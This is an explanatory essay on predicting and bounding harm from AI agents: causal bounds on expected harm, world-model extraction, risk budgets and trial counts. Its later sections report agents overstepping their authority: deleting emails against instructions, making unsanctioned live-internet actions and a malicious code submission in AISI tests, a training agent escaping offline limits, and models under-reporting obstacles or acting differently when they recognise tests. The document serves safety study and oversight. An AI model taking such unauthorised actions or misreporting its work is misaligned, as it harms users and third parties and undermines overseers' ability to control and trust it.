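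max(0, P₀ − P₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(P₀, 1 − P₁)

The lower bound is above 0 only when treatment makes recovery less common. If only 30% recovered with treatment, the treatment would harm between 20% and 50% of patients.

A larger trial of the same two options would measure the 50% and the 60% more precisely, but it would not narrow the range. For the same reason, a trial couldn't distinguish the mild drug from the risky one. Survival would be 50% without treatment and 80% with either drug, so the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Richens, Beard and Thompson can give exact figures only because they specified how each drug works.

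Extra information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose half of them have a genetic marker. Among patients with the marker, 80% recover untreated and 40% recover when treated. Among the others, 20% recover untreated and 80% recover when treated. The overall recovery rates are still 50% and 60%, but we can now tell that the treatment harms between 40% and 60% of patients with the marker and at most 20% of the others. Across all patients, the range is 20% to 40%.

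### Ruling out decisions in a new environment

An AI agent that treats patients has to fill such gaps, and how it fills them can affect what it does next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer from the agent's past decisions and their results. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model, which is a set of variables that each depend by some rule on other variables and on hidden factors. The model covers what usually happens, what would happen if somebody changed a variable from outside, and what would have happened after a different decision. The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to this model, which may be false and which the observer can't see.

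The main assumption is that the agent is grounded in an environment, meaning that for every possible decision, its model gives the same probabilities of what follows as the environment does. This may be reasonable for an agent that learned by trial and error there. This assumption lets the observer predict the agent's choices in that environment, but not necessarily anywhere else.

In their example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and there are five equally common kinds of patient. The observer can see a patient's blood pressure but not their kind.

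| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no |

Suppose treatment B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so an agent chooses B. The agent then moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that sets blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for the 40% who were already at that level, but the record doesn't show how the other 60% would respond. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the record perfectly. In one, B cures 80% of patients at the new clinic and A cures 20%. In the other, B cures 40% and A cures 80%, so an agent with that model would switch to A.

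The observer can still calculate a range for the preference gap, which is the expected utility of one treatment minus that of the other in the agent's model. The patients already at level 1 contribute 0.4 to B's recovery rate and 0.2 to A's, and the rest can add between 0 and 0.6.

| Treatment | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The gap in favour of B is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of A is at least 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both minimums are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

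Theorem 1 gives the general condition. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative has a worst case that beats the decision's best case. When the agent has no other information about the patient, B rules out A if

P(recovers with B, level 1) > P(recovers with A, level 1) + P(level 0)

where all the probabilities come from the training environment. Whenever the condition fails for every alternative, there are models that fit the whole record but disagree about which decision is better.

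In this simple case, more than half of the patients must already have been at level 1 during training, because otherwise the left side cannot exceed P(level 0). If 90% had been at level 1, with recovery rates of 80% for B and 50% for A, B's worst case would be 0.72 and A's best case 0.55. The observer could then be sure that the agent would not choose A. If A were the dangerous treatment, this would be a safety guarantee, but it depends on the new clinic resembling the old one.

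Experience in several environments narrows the range of decisions the agent might make, provided that the agent is grounded in all of them. Vague warnings about a change widen that range. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, and not how, no past behaviour can rule out any decision.

### The harm an agent expects

The same approach gives upper and lower bounds on the harm an agent expects from a decision, relative to a default. Bellot and colleagues use the counterfactual definition and assume that each outcome is either good or bad. Because a grounded agent's model reproduces the observed recovery rates, the range is the one derived above for a trial. If 50% of patients recover without treatment and 60% recover with it, an agent that treats them may expect to harm between 0% and 40% of them. Both bounds are tight, meaning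 that some model consistent with the agent's behaviour reaches each one.

The formula printed in the June 2025 paper instead runs from max(0, P₀ + P₁ − 1) to min(P₀, P₁), which gives 10% to 50% in this example. That is the range for the share of patients who recover either way, so it doesn't fit the paper's own definition of harm. Correcting the formula changes the numbers but not the conclusion that behaviour gives bounds on expected harm.

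The harm an agent expects can also differ from the harm that occurs. In the training environment, both are consistent with the same recovery rates, so they lie in the same range, but they can be at opposite ends of it. The agent may expect to harm nobody while its treatment harms 40% of patients. Benefit minus harm is 10 percentage points in every case, so an agent that maximises recovery will treat everybody however much harm it expects, and its choices don't reveal that expectation.

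Estimates of harm can differ more in a new environment. When every patient's blood pressure is at level 1, B harms nobody relative to A under one of the two models above, and 60% of patients under the other. Watching the agent in its old clinic can't show which model it has, let alone which is true.

Fairness is even harder to infer from an agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the agent expects a decision to have the same value for a person if that person belonged to a different group. The range of differences consistent with the agent's behaviour always includes 0 and has a width of 1, so no record of behaviour can show that the agent means to be unfair or that it is close to being fair.

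### Weaker assumptions

Real agents won't satisfy these assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time. The table gives the minimum preference gaps for the medical agent.

| Assumption | Minimum gap in favour of B | Minimum gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs slightly wrong (by up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
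| No known link between the goals | −1 | −1 |

The figures for slightly wrong beliefs come from a random search over possible beliefs, which can miss the worst case. Direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9 if the agent's probability for any event can be wrong by up to 0.1. In the third row, the agent has learned its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates recovery. In the last row, a gap of −1 is possible whatever the agent has done before, so the method needs some knowledge of what the agent is pursuing.

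The agent may also be an imperfect maximiser that notices only large differences in utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if an alternative is certain to be better by more than some margin. But the range can narrow if the observer knows something about the causes at work, for example that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery.

The theorems also assume unlimited data and a world without feedback loops, and Bellot and colleagues illustrate them only with small worked examples. An observer could ask a language model what it would do in the new clinic, but the researchers caution that its answer may not match its behaviour.

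### Extracting the agent's model

When different models fit the same behaviour, the obvious remedy is to find out which one the agent has. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is partly possible for an agent that can pursue many different goals. They show that the agent's policy contains an approximate model of its surroundings, and they give an algorithm that extracts this model from the choices the agent makes when given different goals, without access to its internal workings.

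The algorithm uses goals that can be met in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a repair script works 70% of the time, and the agent has to commit to getting either at most *k* successes in 100 runs or more than *k*. A competent agent commits to "more" when *k* is 60 and to "at most" when *k* is 80. The value of *k* at which it switches reveals the probability of success.

The theorem describes the agent's competence with two numbers. The depth *n* is the largest number of subgoals that it can complete in sequence. The failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so with δ at 0.1 its chance of success is at least 90% of the best achievable. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the extracted estimate differs from P by at most

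√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With δ at 0.1, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | P = 0.5 | P = 0.01 | P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.0047 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |

The estimate is accurate for common events but poor for rare ones. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error can exceed that probability even if the agent can handle goals with 1,000 stages. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the true probability takes goals with about 220 stages when the probability is 0.5 and about 220,000 when it is 0.001. The error shrinks faster when δ is close to 0, but Richens, Abel and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not have learned about unlikely transitions, which may include the disasters a designer most wants to predict.

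A second theorem shows that an observer can recover nothing about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate results. The proposed limits on an agent's horizon can remove its reason to gather power, but they also remove the long-term competence that would let an observer extract a model from its choices.

Richens, Abel and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth. This is encouraging evidence that the method tolerates uneven competence, but the test world was tiny and the agents could see all of it. The theorem also assumes full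 visibility, and nobody knows what the equivalent theorem would be for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

The extracted model normally describes the real environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. To recover those beliefs, Richens, Abel and colleagues assume that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, instead of assuming that it is competent in the real world. The same algorithm then returns the agent's own model, with the same error bound. An observer who wants to know what harm an agent expects needs this version. It would fail if the agent deliberately made poor choices during the test, because the agent's behaviour would no longer be consistent with its beliefs.

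A model of either kind would let a designer calculate the probability of reaching any state already marked as harmful, as in the earlier example of the two repair scripts. In the treatment example, though, the transition probabilities are just the recovery rates of 50% and 60%, so even with a perfectly extracted model, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. Richens, Abel and colleagues note that reasoning about what would have happened requires further assumptions about structure.

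Unlike doctors, who can't copy a patient, engineers can copy a server, let the agent repair one copy, and leave the other alone. If identical copies respond identically, the comparison shows whether the repair harmed that server, and repeating it on many servers gives a single estimate of the share harmed instead of a range. The method doesn't extend to people who depend on the server, because nobody can copy them.

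## Language-model agents that go beyond their task: measurements and limits

A user who asks which emails to delete hasn't authorised an agent to delete any, but agents built on language models often miss this distinction. Zhang, Li and colleagues reported in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026) that such agents went beyond their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

The team, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, finance and healthcare. Each task has a user instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the agent may read a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post there from the user's account. The agent can complete every task without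 taking any of these unauthorised actions, and it can ask a simulated user for guidance. The test environment doesn't block the actions, so the team can see whether agents take them.

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools). Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the share of runs in which the agent overstepped ranged from 10.5% (with GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6% (with GLM 5.3). Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overstepping.

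| Runs | Share that went beyond authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm | 17.9% |
| Unauthorised action does no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions in the agent's surroundings | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressures, such as a vague request | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not consult the user first | 21.6% |

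The rows on harm and on pressure come from matched pairs of tasks. The difference between the two harm rows could be chance, but the difference between malicious and ordinary pressure probably isn't. Agents overstep less in runs where they consult the user, even after adjustment for the model, harness, effort and area. This doesn't prove that consulting prevents overstepping, since an agent may be more cautious in the runs where it asks.

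Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% also included an unauthorised action, so completing the task does not show that an agent stayed within its authorisation. Tasks whose unauthorised action does no direct harm account for 36.6% of the overstepping. The rest, about 12% of all runs, involved a directly harmful kind of unauthorised action.

The 19.2% figure is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures, which probably raises the figure, but they counted only the actions on each task's list, which lowers it. The 6,864 runs also derive from only 44 original cases. The margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points if all the runs were independent, but about 12 points if every run derived from the same case had the same outcome.

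### The AISI tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found more serious behaviour in a cybersecurity exercise where agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

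Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6% if the runs were independent. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which gives an interval of 10% to 36% for that model. The other was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs.

But the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and other material that one agent had left online. AISI says that the 19 actions form a few connected clusters, so the true uncertainty is greater than these intervals show.

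The conditions were also permissive. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs without this error. OpenAI points out that the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

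### A model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done.

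According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission, or used external tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence and that risk are hard to separate, because an agent that tries to get around every obstacle will sometimes try to get around the limits of its authority too.

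OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports similar results for the two models on most alignment tests. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This matters for overreach because users can correct only the actions they know about.

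### Permissions as a limit on reach

A designer can also limit what an agent is able to do by restricting its tools, credentials and budgets. If the restrictions are enforced, they limit the harm the agent can do directly, and the designer doesn't need to know the agent's goal. For example, if the agent with the full disk has an account that can delete files only in the temporary folder, it can directly destroy only the contents of that folder. The restrictions also limit harm from mistakes, which an impact penalty can't deter.

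A written instruction does not provide such a bound. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete but to take no action until she agreed. It started deleting emails anyway. An account with read-only access to the mailbox would have been enough for the task and would have prevented the deletions.

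The bound has to include everything a permitted action can cause. AISI allowed internet access for downloading tools, but the same access let agents contact real people. A $100 spending limit doesn't cap the damage an agent can do with what it buys. Permissions can also be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that can read customer records and send emails can leak the records, which it couldn't do with either permission alone.

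Permissions are often too coarse to match what the user wants. A mail system can allow reading and forbid deletion, but an agent allowed to edit a program to fix one fault can also rewrite the rest of the file. A shield, which checks each action, can draw finer distinctions if somebody can specify them.

Enforcement can also fail. Mint reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In AISI's exercise, no agent tried to break out of the sandbox that protected the institute's own systems, so the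 exercise doesn't show whether the sandbox would have held. AISI advises against relying on a model not to test its containment.

### Which actions count

A designer who wants to restrict or charge for risky actions first has to say which actions those are. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, offers a definition borrowed from insurance. A contract lists the parts of the outside world that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases, communications with other people and production systems. An action is "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions:

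- It changes the probabilities of what happens next in at least one of those parts, compared with doing nothing.
- The agent can't undo the change by itself, freely and immediately, within time and cost limits set by the contract.

Here is how the definition applies to emails and files, if the contract covers messages to other people and a shared drive.

| Action | Changes a listed part of the world | Agent can undo it at once | Side-effect-bearing |
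|---|---|---|---|
| Save an email as a draft | No | – | No |
| Send an email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete a scratch file in the agent's own workspace | No | – | No |
| Move a shared file to a recycle bin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permanently delete a shared file | Yes | No | Yes |

The answers depend on how each system works. If the mail system holds each message for 30 seconds, the agent may be able to cancel it in time. If only an administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup, the deletion still counts, because the agent can't reverse it alone.

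Chen's term "side-effect-bearing" is broader than the usual meaning of "side effect" because it includes changes the user requested, such as sending an email. But it excludes actions that only gather information. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to find a target figure in its workspace, and it went on to read a private finance file elsewhere on the computer. The agent had no authority to read that file, but Chen's term doesn't cover the action because it changed nothing in the outside world.

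For each side-effect-bearing action, the contract fixes a safe default that serves the same purpose with less authority. For sending an email, the default is saving a draft. Chen then calculates a toll:

toll = risk of loss if the agent acts − risk of loss if it takes the safe default

In the simplest case, the risk is the expected loss. The agent starts with a budget, and a gate allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its risk is no larger than the remaining budget. The gate then deducts the estimate. With a budget of 10 and estimates of 0.02 for each email and 6 for each permanent deletion, the agent could permanently delete one file and send 200 emails, but it could not delete two files.

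Chen proves that if, with probability 1 − δ, every estimate is at least as high as the corresponding true toll, then with at least that probability the true tolls of the permitted actions add up to no more than the budget. This bounds the added risk as judged before each action, not the loss that follows, so an email with a toll of 0.02 could still lead to a loss of 1,000. The guarantee also depends on estimates that take rare disasters into account, which requires a good model of what the action might cause.

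An agent gains nothing by splitting a large action into small ones if the contract adds them all up correctly. Chen notes that this protection doesn't automatically cover actions the agent takes in a new session or through another program, so the contract also needs rules for combining those actions.

### How many clean trials certify a rate

When nobody can calculate the risk, testing can still put an upper limit on it. Suppose an agent causes harm with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

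p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Even if the 44 clean runs in AISI's exercise had been independent, they would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to 6.6%. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if the tester allows in advance for one harmful trial.

An agent can meet the 0.1% standard and still fail this test. If its true rate is 0.05%, the chance of 2,995 clean trials in a row is only 22%. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, give a lower bound on how many trials any test needs if it is to pass such agents reliably. Let q* be the highest acceptable rate of harm and q the agent's true rate, which is lower. The test may certify an agent whose rate is above q* with probability at most α, and it must certify this agent with probability at least 1 − β. The expected number of independent trials is then at least

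kl(1 − β, α)/kl(q, q*)

where kl(a, b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins, written d(a ‖ b) in the bound of Marklund and colleagues. The next table uses a q* of 0.1%, an α of 5% and a β of 10%.

| Agent's true rate of harm | Chance of 2,995 clean trials | Fewest expected trials for a reliable test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | about 3,500 |
| 0.05% | 22% | about 15,500 |
| 0.09% | 7% | about 459,000 |

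The number of trials needed grows quickly as the true rate approaches the limit, because the tester has to distinguish two nearly equal rates. The bound also applies to tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. As q and β approach 0, the bound approaches about 2,994 trials, which agrees with the 3/n rule.

A developer changing an existing agent can avoid some of this work by using the agent's old records. Zhao and colleagues used a log of 7,200 episodes from a coding agent to predict the effect of a gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. They counted breaking a rule of the test environment as harm. From the log alone, they could only estimate that the probability of harm with the gate was between 24.4% and 34.5%, because the log didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. They then reran only the episodes that the gate would have interrupted,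 starting from saved copies of the environment. This gave an estimate of 27.9%, compared with 28.8% in live runs. For two such gates, the reruns took half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to decide whether to approve the gates.

### Rare catastrophes and changed conditions

A certified rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 harmful outcomes in a million jobs, and it doesn't limit how bad any of them is. The calibrated penalty has a similar limitation because it controls an average loss. If a catastrophe would be unacceptable even once in a million jobs, certifying a low enough rate would take three million trials, and running them in the real world could cause the catastrophe. Most of the trials would therefore have to be simulated, and the result would depend on how accurate the simulation is.

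The trials must also resemble the agent's future work. Three thousand runs of one task without incident establish a rate only for that task. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an agent did harm in 17.8% of runs when it started in a clean workspace and in 11.5% when it took over a workspace from another agent. The simpler test overstated the danger here, but in other cases it could understate it. Telling an agent about a gate also changed its behaviour, and more episodes ended in a stop than the old records had predicted.

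How often an agent goes beyond its task can depend heavily on the test conditions, as results for GPT-6 Astra show. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations AISI published on 28 September, Astra carried out an unsanctioned attack on a simulated software supplier in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in AISI's simulations, and the two tests looked for different kinds of overreach. No number of further clean runs in the first test would have revealed the behaviour in the second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now states that an absence of observed failures doesn't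 establish reliability across settings.

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. If an agent is more careful when it detects a test, clean trials give too low an upper limit on how often it oversteps in real use. Trials can also overstate the risk, because an agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. AISI acknowledges that awareness of the simulation could have influenced its results for Astra.
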